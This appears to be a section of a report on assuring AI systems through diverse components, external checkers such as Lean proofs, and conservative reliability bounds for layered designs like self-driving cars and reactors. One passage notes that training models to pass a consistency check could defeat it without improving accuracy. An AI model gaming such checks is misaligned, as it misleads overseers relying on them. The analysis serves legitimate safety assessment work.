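Chen tested four routers on a set of 15 models, and the best captured about 9% of the gain a perfect router would achieve, which was too little to distinguish from zero. One of the four, a language model given descriptions of the other models' strengths, sent every question to the best single model. Across all 455 possible groups of three models, majority votes averaged 10 percentage points below the group's best member on hard questions and 2 points below on easier ones.

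Diversity helped when the models were about equally good. Chen compared groups of different models to repeated answers from the best single model. The correlation between errors was 0.42 for the mixed groups and 0.80 for the repeated answers, and the mixed groups were 2.7 percentage points more accurate on average. The gain is small, but it supports choosing models that are both accurate and different. Adding weaker models for variety can easily make the vote worse.

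### What agreement hides

Panels are more useful for finding doubtful answers than for settling them. On MNLI, Kohli's nine judges were unanimous on 319 of the 1,000 items, and 9.1% of those verdicts were wrong. When at least one judge disagreed, the majority was wrong 37% of the time. A person who reviewed every split vote, or 68% of the items, would see about 250 of the panel's 280 errors. The remaining 29 errors would go unnoticed because all nine judges made them.

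Gorbett and colleagues studied this problem by measuring false agreement, the share of all false claims that both models in a pair accept. Suppose that one model accepts 10% of false claims and another accepts 5%. If their errors are independent, both accept 0.5%, and disagreement reveals nine-tenths of the second model's errors. If the first model makes every error that the second does, both accept 5%, and disagreement reveals none of the second model's errors.

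Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models from five families on five data sets, which gave 498 combinations of model pair and data set. They read each model's verdict in two ways, from the probability it gave to the answer "Yes" and with a probe, a simple classifier trained to recognise true claims from the model's internal activations. After adjusting the outputs so that both methods classified the same number of claims as true, they found false agreement of 13.3% for the outputs and 9.1% for the probes. The probes did better because they were more accurate, even though their errors were at least as correlated as those of the outputs. On average, disagreement between two probes revealed only about 40% of the better one's errors.

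Pairing models from different families hardly helped. The average correlation between the probes' errors fell from 0.36 within families to 0.26 across them, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second type of probe, false agreement rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

Pairing models from different companies reduces false agreement only slightly, because correlation accounts for only about half of it. The other half is the overlap that two error-prone models would have by chance, which changing the supplier does not reduce. Among the families with more than one model, pairing across families lowered the part due to correlation from 4.9% to 3.8% of false claims, while the chance overlap rose from 4.9% to 5.1%. False agreement ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so developers would learn much more by testing a pair than by checking which companies made the models.

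Such a test normally requires someone to know which claims are false. Gorbett and colleagues measure part of the shared error without that knowledge. They give both models two claims of which exactly one must be true, such as that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one. If both models accept both claims, they must have made an error in common. The share of claim pairs on which this happens, called the consistency floor, is therefore a minimum for false agreement.

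The check misses what they call a shared flip, in which both models accept the false claim and reject the true one. In their example, two models judge 100 such claim pairs and both accept the false claim in ten of them. In six of those ten, both also accept the true claim, so the check certifies that both models accept the false claim in at least 6% of pairs. The other four are shared flips, which look exactly like correct answers. More unlabelled data cannot reveal them, because the models' verdicts would be the same if the other claim in each pair were the true one.

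On three of the data sets, between 8% and 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, but the consistency check could certify only that at least 2% to 11% were. The check detects a smaller share of errors as models become more consistent. If a model never contradicts itself, its only errors are flips, in which it accepts the false claim in a pair and rejects the true one. The check can't detect flips, so the error rate it certifies falls to zero however often the model is wrong. Developers who trained their models to pass the check could therefore make it useless without making the models more accurate. The check also requires well-formed pairs of claims, because accepting both claims is not an error if both are true.

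Gorbett and colleagues also trained a classifier on both models' activations to find false claims that both models accept. Given a false claim and a true one, it ranked the false one as more suspicious 82% of the time on familiar data sets, but only about 65% on unfamiliar ones. On familiar data, it did no better with both models' activations than with one model's, and ordinary truth probes reached 90%. A more accurate checker was more useful than this comparison of two weak ones.

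### Checkers that are not learned

Conventional software can check some language model outputs instead. A program can test whether a schedule books the same room twice, and a simulator can estimate whether a proposed wing produces enough lift. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that it does not matter how the model produced such a design, as long as it passes checks by traditionally engineered and assured tools. The safety argument then relies on the tool, much as it relies on the backup guard in a car.

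In a common use of this method, a language model translates a written requirement into a formal language. A verification tool checks the result and returns an error report or a counterexample if it finds a problem, and the model tries again until the tool accepts. Extra attempts only use more computing time if the checker never accepts a wrong answer, but with a weaker checker, each attempt is another chance for a mistake to get through. For example, if a test suite accepts 1% of faulty programs and a model submits 100 faulty programs, the chance that at least one passes is about 63%, assuming each has an independent chance of passing.

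The tool must also be able to analyse what the model produces. An aerodynamic simulator may fail on an aircraft whose left and right sides differ, so it can be unreliable for an original design. For a negotiating strategy, there may be no reliable tool at all. Bloomfield and Rushby note that the only automatic check before such a strategy is used may be another AI system, which brings back the problem of shared errors.

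Ordinary prose is also difficult to check, though software can sometimes check part of it. In the study of Colombian law, only about half of the legal provisions the models cited were correct, and the rest were either the wrong provision or did not exist. A program could catch the invented ones by looking up each citation, but deciding whether a real provision applies to the case takes legal judgement. Bloomfield and Rushby discuss a more ambitious approach, in which a model presents its answer as the conclusion of a formal argument. Software can easily check the logic, but it also has to check the premises against some source of facts, and Bloomfield and Rushby regard the result as only weakly assured.

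### The Riemann hypothesis as a test case

In mathematics, conventional checking of a language model's work has gone much further. The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, states that all the non-trivial zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, lie on a single line. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that people announce proofs every year and almost all are wrong. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's model Claude. It consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. There was no paper for people to read. According to Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, Alpöge explained that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

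The people who maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof the next day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes four checks. Experts had vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib. Dozens of people compiled the code and obtained the same raw proof file. Two independent tools confirmed that the file proves exactly Mathlib's statement. Finally, several proof checkers accepted the raw proof, including Lean's official kernel (the program that normally checks each step) and programs that outsiders wrote in different languages.

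Nobody had to trust Claude or Alpöge for any of this. The checkers are also much less likely than a second language model to repeat the generator's mistakes. A question that is hard for one model is often hard for another, but a proof checker applies the same fixed rules to every line, whatever the theorem. Using several checkers adds traditional redundancy, because a false proof would pass them all only if each had a bug that let it through.

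Torres describes a contrasting case from the same month. The mathematician Ravi Vakil posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the hypothesis, written without Lean, and within hours readers using AI models reported problems in it. Language models can be valuable critics, since people can examine each problem they report. But a failure to find problems would not have shown that the draft was correct.

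The two methods can also be used together. Lean's website describes a project called Tau Ceti in which AI systems write and review formal mathematics. People plan the work, and Lean's kernel checks the proofs.

In their 2025 report, Bloomfield and Rushby call language models "model-free", meaning that their output comes from statistical association and not from any explicit model of the world, though they allow that training may produce implicit models. They therefore expect language models to fail often. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis makes it hard to accept this as a general account of what current models can do. The proof does fit their advice to put the trust in the checker, which applies equally to a brilliant generator and a poor one.

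A proof checker cannot determine whether the formal statement matches what people intended. Suppose someone asks for a program that sorts a list but specifies only that the output must be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets that specification, and a checker would correctly accept a proof that it does. For the Riemann hypothesis, the risk was small because people had written the statement before the proof existed. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) reports on that work. The certifiers also put the statement in a separate file that depends only on Mathlib, so a mathematician can inspect it without reading any of the 17 million lines.

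For software in use, the formal description must also match the program that runs. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, uses Lean to verify Cedar, a language for rules about who may access what. According to Lean's website, AWS engineers prove security properties of a model of Cedar, then run the model and the production code on the same inputs and compare the results. The proof covers every case in the model, but the evidence that the production code matches it comes from testing.

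## What does modest confidence allow one to claim about the whole system?

Diverse learned components fail together far more often than chance would produce, and measuring how often takes almost as much testing as measuring the safety of the whole system. A developer therefore cannot multiply two failure probabilities and offer the product as a safety claim. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that diversity can still support a smaller claim, and that a system can be built to need only that claim.

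### A smaller claim for the learned layers

Their argument has four steps and applies to a car with three layers: a main driving system, a separate safety system that also uses learned perception, and an emergency braking system that uses no machine learning.

1. The two learned layers differ in function and construction, which justifies modest confidence that one will often succeed where the other fails.
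2. Modest confidence is too little to show that the car is dependable.
3. It is enough to show that the emergency brakes will have to act only at a tolerable rate.
4. Engineers can assure the emergency brakes by conventional means, so the safety claim rests on the brakes.

The learned layers do not have to fail independently for this to work. Bloomfield and Rushby think that nobody can validate independence to the level a safety claim would need, but that a developer can reach modest confidence in it and detect signs that it is absent. If that confidence is misplaced, the car still stops when necessary, but it makes more emergency stops than its passengers would like.

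Developers can also test the smaller claim directly. Bloomfield and Rushby do not say what rate is tolerable, but suppose the limit is one emergency intervention in 1,000 hours, or about one every three years for someone who drives 300 hours a year. About 4,600 hours of representative driving without an intervention would give 99% confidence that the car meets this limit, and twenty test cars could drive that far in a month. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend tracking such lesser claims throughout a product's life, because poor results can reveal trouble before anyone is hurt.

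The argument is modelled on the sequence of control, limitation and shutdown systems in a nuclear power station, described earlier. Engineers build the control and limitation systems carefully, but only the shutdown system has to guarantee the level of safety set for nuclear power. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, the limitation system "almost certainly" reduces the number of shutdowns, and nobody has to calculate by how much.

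All three of these systems use conventional software, so applying the idea to a car with two learned layers extends it. The last layer is also easier to build for a reactor than for a car. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, describe how nuclear engineers define the safe range by pressure, temperature, neutron flux and flow, so they don't have to sense the core in detail. A car has no similarly short list of readings that would show a child about to step into the road.

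The British reactor Sizewell B shows how engineers can rely less on one safety layer by relying more on another. Its safety system combines software-based primary protection with a simpler secondary system built in hardware, and either can shut the reactor down. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) recounts that the software originally had to achieve a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of 10⁻⁴. Experts could not agree that the evidence supported this figure with enough confidence. A review of the whole plant then found that 10⁻³ would be enough, partly because the hardware system could support a stronger claim than before. The regulators accepted the plant on that basis, and testing after licensing supported 10⁻³ with high confidence.

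Even the nuclear industry has no agreed measure of diversity. Many plants have a diverse system that acts if the main protection system suffers a common-cause failure. The IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency, notes that design criteria for these diverse systems vary between countries and that there is no consensus on how much diversity is adequate.

### High confidence in a modest bound, or the reverse

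"Modest confidence" can mean high confidence in a modest bound, such as 99% confidence that a component's pfd is below 10⁻³, or modest confidence in a strict bound, such as 80% confidence that it is below 10⁻⁶. The second may support a much weaker claim about the system, even though its bound is stricter.

To compare the two, Bishop and colleagues calculate the probability that the component fails on the next demand, given everything the assessor believes. This is the average of all the pfds the assessor thinks possible, weighted by how likely each one is. An assessor may be able to say only that the pfd is at most y, with a doubt of x that this is true. The conservative reading of that belief is that the pfd is exactly y if the assessor is right, and 1 if the assessor is wrong, which means that the component always fails. The average is then

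(1 − x)y + x = x + y − xy.

For 95% confidence in 10⁻⁴, x is 0.05 and the result is about 0.05, or one demand in twenty. Almost all of that figure comes from the 5% doubt, so the same confidence in 10⁻⁹ would still give 0.05.

Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007) calculate in *Confidence* that, to treat 10⁻³ as a safe figure for a system's probability of failure on demand (pfd), an expert needs 99.91% confidence that the pfd is below 10⁻⁴. A claim of 10⁻⁵ would take more than 99.999% confidence in a bound even lower than 10⁻⁵. They doubt that real experts would ever express such confidence, or be believed if they did.

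The result depends heavily on how bad the component could be if the assessor is wrong. Bloomfield and colleagues mention that an assessor might be sure that any error is at most a factor of 100, though they consider this harder to defend. The last column of the table applies that limit.

| Belief | Worst-case chance of failure | Worst case if the pfd is at most 100 times the bound |
|---|---|---|
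| 99.9% confidence in 10⁻³ | 0.002 | 0.0011 |
| 99% confidence in 10⁻³ | 0.011 | 0.002 |
| 95% confidence in 10⁻⁴ | 0.05 | 0.0006 |
| 80% confidence in 10⁻⁶ | 0.2 | 0.00002 |

Without the limit, high confidence in a modest bound is far better than lower confidence in a strict one, but with the limit it is worse. An assessor who offers 80% confidence in a strict bound therefore has to explain what happens in the other 20% of cases.

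A small amount of testing can provide part of the explanation, because a component that nearly always fails is unlikely to pass even a few tests. In one of Bishop and colleagues' examples, the expert is 95% confident that the probability of failure on demand (pfd) is at most 0.0005. The worst-case chance of failure is 0.05 before any tests, 0.013 after one success, 0.0023 after ten and 0.0007 after a hundred. By the same method, 95% confidence in a bound of 10⁻⁴, followed by 1,000 successes, gives a worst case of about 1.2 × 10⁻⁴. More successes bring the figure closer to the original bound but never below it, unless the assessor also sees some chance that the component has no faults. The assessor still has to justify the initial 95% confidence.

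Some engineers object that this method is absurdly pessimistic. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) calls the objection misguided, because the method can be only as pessimistic as the assessor's beliefs and observations allow. That is a fair reply to an assessor who has more evidence to offer, but the worst case is still far from what most experts believe. Bloomfield and colleagues also modelled an expert whose beliefs about the pfd follow a smooth, skewed curve that peaks at 0.003. If this expert is 67% confident that the pfd is below 0.01, the mean pfd is 0.01, whereas the conservative formula gives 0.34.

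The doubt matters even with the smoother curve, since an average of 0.01 is more than three times the value the expert considers most likely. Bloomfield and colleagues saw a similar effect when they asked 12 European specialists to judge a safety function. Three of them gave it a very high failure rate. The group was about 90% confident that the pfd was below 0.01, yet its judgements implied an average of 0.01.

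Bloomfield and Rushby use "weak", "modest" and "strong" both for levels of assurance, which stand for failure rates, and for degrees of confidence. They write that diverse perception can justify "modest confidence", but a few pages later they label the same layers "weakly assured". The weaker label is safer to use in a calculation, and it suggests a claim of about 10⁻³ for the learned layers together.

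### A worked example

Suppose, purely for illustration, that a car meets a hazardous demand once every 100 hours. A hazardous demand is one that will end in a crash unless some layer responds correctly. Suppose also that the main learned channel fails on one such demand in 1,000 and the safety channel on one in 100. The backup has to act only if both fail.

If the two channels fail independently, the backup faces

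0.01 × 10⁻³ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁷ demands per hour.

With a correlation of 0.1 between their failures, the formula given earlier for two channels puts the chance that both fail at

10⁻⁵ + 0.1 × √(0.001 × 0.999 × 0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 3.2 × 10⁻⁴,

which means about 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ demands per hour on the backup. If the overlap is complete, the safety channel fails whenever the main one does and adds nothing, so the backup faces 10⁻⁵ demands per hour. The correlation is then only about 0.31, the highest possible for two channels with such different failure rates.

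Now add a backup that fails on one demand in 10,000:

| Overlap between the learned channels | Demands on the backup per hour | Crashes per hour |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond chance | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻¹¹ |
| Correlation of 0.1 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Complete | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁹ |

A fleet of a million cars, each driven 300 hours a year, would need the backup 30 times a year in the best case and 3,000 times in the worst. Even the worst case is only one intervention per 100,000 hours, far too rare for most drivers to notice. With complete overlap, the fleet would still have only about one crash every three years. The main attraction of Bloomfield and Rushby's argument is that the developer can make both claims without knowing the correlation.

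However, the safety claim in this example depends on both the backup and the main learned channel. If every hazardous demand reached the backup, a pfd of 10⁻⁴ would allow 10⁻⁶ crashes per hour. The main channel lowers that rate to 10⁻⁹ by handling 999 of every 1,000 demands. To achieve 10⁻⁹ alone, the backup would need a pfd of 10⁻⁷. In a strict version of the argument, the backup is good enough to meet the safety target whatever the learned layers do, and they affect only how often it has to act. In a looser version, the demand rate is part of the safety calculation, so the assessor has to trust the learned layers to some extent. Bloomfield and Rushby's wording fits the strict version, but a developer whose backup reaches only 10⁻⁴ needs the looser one.

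The system requires little trust in its learned layers. Suppose the assessor is 95% confident that these layers together fail on no more than one hazardous demand in 1,000. By the conservative formula, they might fail on up to 5.1% of demands. The backup would then have to make an emergency stop about once in 2,000 hours, or every six or seven years for a typical driver. A 5% doubt would be too large to support a safety claim, but here it affects only how often the backup has to act.

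The backup needs much more certainty. With 99% confidence in its pfd of 10⁻⁴, the formula gives a pfd of about 0.01, a hundred times worse than the figure in the example. According to *Assurance 2.0* (2020), the doubt about a conclusion is at most the sum of the doubts about the claims that support it, so 95% confidence in the demand rate and 99% in the backup guarantee only 94% for the two together. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) warns that even 95% confidence in the main claim may easily be too little where the risk is high.

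### The demands that reach the backup

The example multiplies the rate of demands on the backup by the backup's failure probability, which again assumes independence, this time between the backup and the layers in front of it. The backup's failure probability of 10⁻⁴ would normally come from analysis and tests that cover hazardous demands in general. But the demands that reach it in use are ones that two perception systems have already failed to handle, and some of these, such as a dark object in heavy spray, may be hard for any sensor.

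In the earlier example of two programs, the failure of one made the other roughly 80 times more likely to fail. A similar effect would raise the backup's pfd from 10⁻⁴ to about 10⁻² on the demands it actually receives. The last column of the next table gives the highest crash rate mathematically possible if the backup fails on one hazardous demand in 10,000 overall.

| Overlap between the learned channels | Crashes per hour if the backup fails on 1% of the demands it receives | Highest possible |
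|---|---|---|
| None beyond chance | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁷ |
| Correlation of 0.1 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁶ |
| Complete | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁶ |

With complete overlap and a pfd of 10⁻², the car has 10⁻⁷ crashes per hour. Even if all of them were fatal, that would be about a third of the present rate of fatal accidents on American roads. This is still far short of the 100-fold improvement that Bloomfield and Rushby think the public may expect.

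Ordinary tests may reveal little about how the backup performs on hazardous demands that defeat both learned channels. If the channels fail independently, only one hazardous demand in 100,000 reaches the backup, which could fail on every one of these and still have an overall pfd below 10⁻⁴. A test on 46,000 randomly chosen hazardous demands, enough for 99% confidence in a pfd of 10⁻⁴, would include on average less than one that defeats both channels, or about 15 if the correlation were 0.1. So as the learned channels improve, tests on general demands become less informative about the demands that remain for the backup.

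Some evidence suggests that this happens in practice. In the simulations by Terrosi and colleagues described earlier, the monitor averted a smaller share of the dangers as the learned driver improved. The effect was much milder between the camera and lidar detectors that Cao and colleagues compared. At close range, a miss by the camera nearly doubled lidar's chance of missing the same object. But both detectors failed often, and the increase can be far larger when failures are rare.

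A well-chosen backup may avoid much of the problem. Many of the demands that learned perception fails on are difficult because the object looks unusual, and a radar that only has to detect something solid 20 metres ahead does not need to recognise it. That difficulty is specific to the learned layers, so it gives little reason to expect the backup to fail. The argument is much weaker if the backup uses the same camera or cannot respond to the type of danger, as with emergency brakes in a side-on crash. A developer therefore has to explain why each known cause of failure in the learned layers would not also make the backup fail.

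The developer can also run the learned layers on recorded or simulated driving, collect the scenes in which both fail, and test the backup on those scenes. About 460 successes without a failure would support a pfd of 10⁻² on such demands with 99% confidence. With the correlation of 0.1, however, collecting 460 such scenes on the road would take around 140 million hours. Simulation is much quicker, but it can include only difficulties that someone has thought to simulate.

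The hard demands also may not run out as developers fix the ones they find. Bloomfield and Rushby compare two systems that each suffer a serious failure once in a million demands. One has 100 faults, each causing a failure once in 100 million demands. The other has 100,000 faults, each causing a failure once in 100 billion. After a billion demands, the developers of the first system will have seen practically all its faults and could have fixed them. The developers of the second will have seen about 1%, so fixing those would leave the failure rate almost unchanged. If learned perception resembles the second system, as Bloomfield and Rushby suspect, most of the demands that reach the backup will be of kinds nobody has met before.

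### Systems without an assured backup

Without an assured backup, the claim for the learned layers becomes the claim for the whole system. In the example, the car would crash between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁵ times per hour. If every crash were fatal, the lower rate would be three times better than that of American drivers and the higher rate about 30 times worse. The developer can't tell which rate is closer to the truth without knowing how correlated the layers' failures are. With only 95% confidence in 10⁻³ for the two layers together, the conservative estimate is one crash in about 2,000 hours, which no regulator would accept as evidence of safety.

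Such a car might drive well. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that a system they consider impossible to assure may generally behave well, but say that nobody can guarantee it. In their 2024 paper on AI assurance, they write that a design with a weakly assured component must generally include another component that compensates for it, such as a strongly assured guard. Another learned layer would not fill that role, because many of the same demands would probably be difficult for it too.

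Developers often give the role to a person instead, such as a driver who must be ready to take over or an employee who approves what a language model proposes. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that people who supervise automation tend either to ignore it or to trust it completely. This creates a problem for the demand-reduction argument, because the human backup may become less reliable as the learned layers improve. Emergency brakes that have not acted for ten years should work as well as before if someone maintains them, but a person who has not had to intervene for ten years has probably stopped paying attention.

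### When modest confidence is enough

Some systems do not need an assured backup, because their failures do not immediately threaten lives or critical property. Bloomfield and Rushby think statistically valid testing could provide adequate assurance for many of these. They add that the usual AI benchmarks do not qualify. A benchmark is normally a fixed collection assembled for convenience, not a random sample of real use.

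Redundancy can add to the evidence. A lender worried about racial bias in a language model that assesses loan applications could run each application several times, with a different race or gender each time, and compare the decisions. Bloomfield and Rushby consider this a weak but legitimate reason to believe that the hazard is under control, and would combine it with statistical testing to reach modest confidence. However, they note in discussing training data that a model can use a postcode as a substitute for race. If only the stated race changes between runs, the postcode stays the same and every run could make the same biased decision.

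The amount of harm also depends on how widely the system is used. A failure rate of 10⁻³ might be acceptable for a program that a small firm uses to sort a few hundred invoices a year, but in a service that decides a million benefit claims, it means 1,000 wrong decisions.

Larger harms can be acceptable if people can recover from them. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a train that fails and stays stopped until someone takes it out of service. The failure causes delay and expense, but nobody is hurt. They see a place for "learning by doing" with new technology when the effects of failure are tolerable, but rule it out as a main defence where the harm would be irreversible or serious for society.

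Recovery is possible only if someone notices the failure in time. OpenAI's speech-to-text system Whisper sometimes adds phrases that nobody said. In business meeting notes, a participant would probably spot and correct them. But Bloomfield and Rushby warn that in medical records the same fault can produce a wrong list of prescribed drugs, and a nurse who was not at the consultation has no reason to question it.

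For a recoverable system, the rate of unnoticed failures may therefore matter more than the total failure rate. Diverse components can reduce it considerably. With Kohli's panel of nine language models, a person who correctly resolved every split vote would have left about 3% of the verdicts wrong. That error rate could be good enough for sorting customer feedback, where a wrong label does little damage, but it would be far too high for a list of prescriptions, even though nine models had agreed on every entry.

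## How much more can be claimed when the backup is simple and fully analysed?

A backup may fail on only one hazardous demand in 10,000 and still fail on most of the demands that defeat the learned layers. A backup with no faults works on those demands too. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) uses this fact to put an upper bound on how often a two-channel system fails, without assuming that the channels fail independently.

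The system has a complex channel, A, and a simple one, B, and either can make the system safe. The Sizewell B reactor prompted the work. Its primary protection software has about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to claim that it has no faults. The secondary system is simpler, so a claim that it has no faults is at least plausible.

Littlewood and Rushby call a channel perfect if its design never causes a critical failure, however long it operates. A perfect channel may still violate requirements that do not matter for safety, and the analysis leaves out worn or broken hardware. Nobody can be certain that B is perfect, so the assessor assigns a probability that it is not.

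### Why the two numbers can be multiplied

Write p for A's pfd and m for the probability that B is imperfect. The argument has four steps:

1. The system fails only if A and B both fail on the same demand.
2. A perfect B never fails, so a system failure requires A to fail and B to be imperfect.
3. An imperfect B might still work on many of the demands that A fails on. To be safe, assume that it fails on all of them. The chance of a system failure is then at most the chance that A fails and B is imperfect.
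4. Whether B is perfect does not vary from one demand to the next. For someone who already knows p and m, learning that B is imperfect does not change the chance that A fails on this demand, so the two probabilities can be multiplied.

The result is

P(system fails) ≤ p × m.

If A has a pfd of 10⁻³ and the probability that B has a fault is also 10⁻³, the system fails on at most one demand in a million. Two channels that each have a pfd of 10⁻³ would not support that claim. They would fail together on about one demand in 10,000 if their failures had a correlation of 0.1, and on one in 1,000 if their failures overlapped completely. When A fails, the demand is probably hard, so B is more likely to fail on it if B has a fault, but A's failure does not make B more likely to have a fault.

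The two figures of 10⁻³ mean different things. A fails about once in 1,000 demands. For B, the figure means that if 1,000 equally skilled teams built the channel by the same process, about one version would have a fault. Every car in a fleet has the same version, so B is perfect in all of them or in none. Over a million demands, a system with a pfd of exactly 10⁻⁶ has about a 37% chance of no failures. For A and B together, the chance is at least 99.9%, but in the other 0.1% of cases, where B has a fault, the system could fail about 1,000 times.

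### What the assessor does not know

The derivation treats p and m as known numbers, but a real assessor has only beliefs about them. Littlewood and Rushby compare this to tossing a coin. Someone who knows that a coin is fair still cannot predict the next toss. Someone whose coin may be bent is also unsure of the chance of heads, but could reduce that uncertainty by tossing the coin repeatedly.

The second kind can reintroduce dependence. Suppose an assessor is 99% sure that the developers understood the hazard. If they did, p and m are both 0.0001, and if they misunderstood it, both are 0.09. The average of each is then about 10⁻³, but the average of p × m is about 8 × 10⁻⁵, about 80 times the product of the averages. The mathematics is the same as for demands of varying difficulty, except that here the assessor's opinion of the whole project varies.

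Littlewood and Rushby argue that only something common to both channels, such as a misread requirement or a shared mechanism, should link an assessor's beliefs about them. In their view, channel A's trouble with certain demands is no evidence about whether the backup, channel B, is perfect, because a proof covers every demand equally. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017), in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, allow for the possibility that a failure of A suggests the whole problem is difficult, and so that B is less likely to be perfect. This second view seems safer wherever the evidence for B falls short of a complete proof.

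To deal with common causes, Littlewood and Rushby set aside a probability C that both channels are certain to fail. The bound becomes

C + (1 − C) × p × m,

where p and m are now the assessor's average values in the absence of a common cause. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture*, a textbook chapter on the method, uses 10⁻³ for each channel and 10⁻⁵ for C. The result is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, eleven times the simple product, and nine-tenths of it comes from C. Improving both channels to 10⁻⁴ would lower the product to 10⁻⁸ but leave the total at about 10⁻⁵.

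The figure for C comes from a British nuclear rule that assessors should not claim a probability below 10⁻⁵ for common-cause faults. Littlewood and Rushby think 10⁻⁷ could be plausible for the common causes alone, but they prefer 10⁻⁵ because C must also cover any other dependence between the assessor's beliefs. This is cautious, but it means a convention largely determines the final figure.

Littlewood and Povyakalo (2013), in *Conservative reasoning about the probability of failure on demand*, avoid C by asking the assessor about each channel separately. They multiply the claims and add the doubts. If the assessor is 95% confident that p is below 10⁻³ and 95% confident that m is below 10⁻³, the system's pfd is below 10⁻⁶ with at least 90% confidence. The product can exceed 10⁻⁶ only if at least one of the two claims is wrong, and the chance of that is at most 5% + 5%, however the beliefs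 are related.

The 10% doubt is a serious problem for anyone who needs the average chance of failure. Littlewood and Povyakalo give an example with 95% confidence that p is below 10⁻⁵ and 95% confidence that m is below 10⁻². The bound on the average depends on what else the assessor can say:

| What the assessor can add | Bound on the system's average pfd |
|---|---|
| Nothing | about 0.05 |
| p is certainly below 10⁻³ and m certainly below 10⁻¹ | about 5 × 10⁻⁶ |
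| The averages of p and m are no higher than 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻² | about 10⁻⁵ |

The last two figures differ from those in the paper. The paper gives 10⁻⁵ for the second row, but its own formula gives the figure shown here, and Zhao and colleagues' later calculation agrees with the formula. The paper's figure for the third row, 2 × 10⁻⁶, is too low. An assessor could hold all the stated beliefs and still assign a probability of nearly 10⁻⁵ to p and m both being 1, which alone would make the average almost 10⁻⁵. The average cannot exceed 10⁻⁵, because the system never fails more often than A does.

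An assessor who can describe a full range of beliefs about each channel loses much less. In another of Littlewood and Povyakalo's examples, the average values are 0.00048 for p and 0.0047 for m. The system pfd would be about 2.3 × 10⁻⁶ if the beliefs were independent, and the bound that allows for any dependence is about 7 × 10⁻⁶. They also show that engineers can make up for dependence by multiplying deliberately pessimistic figures, if each figure is at least one standard deviation above the assessor's average for that channel. This rule applies to multiplying A's pfd by B's probability of imperfection, not to multiplying two pfds.

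### A backup that is almost perfect

The assessor still has to justify a value for m. The best evidence is a formal specification that captures the critical properties, a proof that the software meets it, and tests without failures. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that values from 10⁻² to 10⁻⁴ are credible, but acknowledge that nobody has experience of assessing such probabilities. A single failure in a final test would also invalidate the claim, because it would show that the channel is not perfect, and the developer would have to replace the whole channel.

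Tests are weak evidence of perfection, since a program that fails once in a billion demands would pass nearly any test that a perfect one would. Zhao and colleagues report that, under the most pessimistic assumptions, even an infinite run of successes may not raise confidence in perfection at all. They therefore require only that a channel be quasi-perfect, meaning that its pfd is no higher than some tiny value ε, chosen so that failures are unlikely during the life of the system. For example, a reactor that needs its protection system twice a year will make about 100 demands on it over 50 years. If ε is 10⁻⁴, a quasi-perfect channel has at least a 99% chance of handling them all.

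Now let m be the probability that B is not quasi-perfect. If B is quasi-perfect, it fails on at most a fraction ε of demands. If it is not, assume as before that it fails whenever A does. Adding the two cases gives

P(system fails) ≤ ε(1 − m) + p × m.

If p and m are both 10⁻³ and ε is 10⁻⁷, the bound is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁶, only slightly worse than the bound for perfection. Zhao and colleagues also apply the rule of multiplying claims and adding doubts. If we have 95% confidence in 10⁻⁵ for A and 95% confidence in 10⁻² for B, we can have 90% confidence that the system's pfd is below 1.99 × 10⁻⁷, compared with 10⁻⁷ under the original definition.

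The formula does not multiply ε by p, because B's rare failures might all occur on demands where A also fails. An ε of 10⁻⁴, as in the reactor example, would raise the bound to about 10⁻⁴ and cancel most of the benefit of the second channel. The definition of "almost perfect" therefore has to be as strict as the claim for the whole system.

Relaxing the definition makes tests more informative. In one of Zhao and colleagues' illustrations, A has a pfd below 10⁻⁴, ε is 10⁻⁶, and B starts with at least a 22% chance of being perfect. They based that figure loosely on the six of 27 student programs that never failed in Knight and Leveson's experiment. After 100,000 tests of B without a failure, the bound on the system's pfd is 7.4 × 10⁻⁵, with 85% confidence. After 10 million such tests, it drops to 10⁻⁶. Under the original definition, the bound is 7.6 × 10⁻⁵ in both cases.

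However, about 4.6 million tests without a failure would show, with 99% confidence, that B alone has a pfd below 10⁻⁶. The system cannot fail more often than B does, so in this example the developer could have made the same claim without considering A. The method is more useful when analysis has already shown that quasi-perfection is likely, because a small m then replaces millions of tests.

### When the backup acts for no reason

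Either channel can stop the system, so adding B also adds a source of needless stops. Missed hazards can happen only when there is a hazard, but a needless stop can happen at any time. Littlewood and Rushby analyse this for a monitor that watches a complex channel and intervenes when it detects danger. The risk per hour is at most

c₁(M₁ + F × m₁) + c₂(M₂ + g × m₂).

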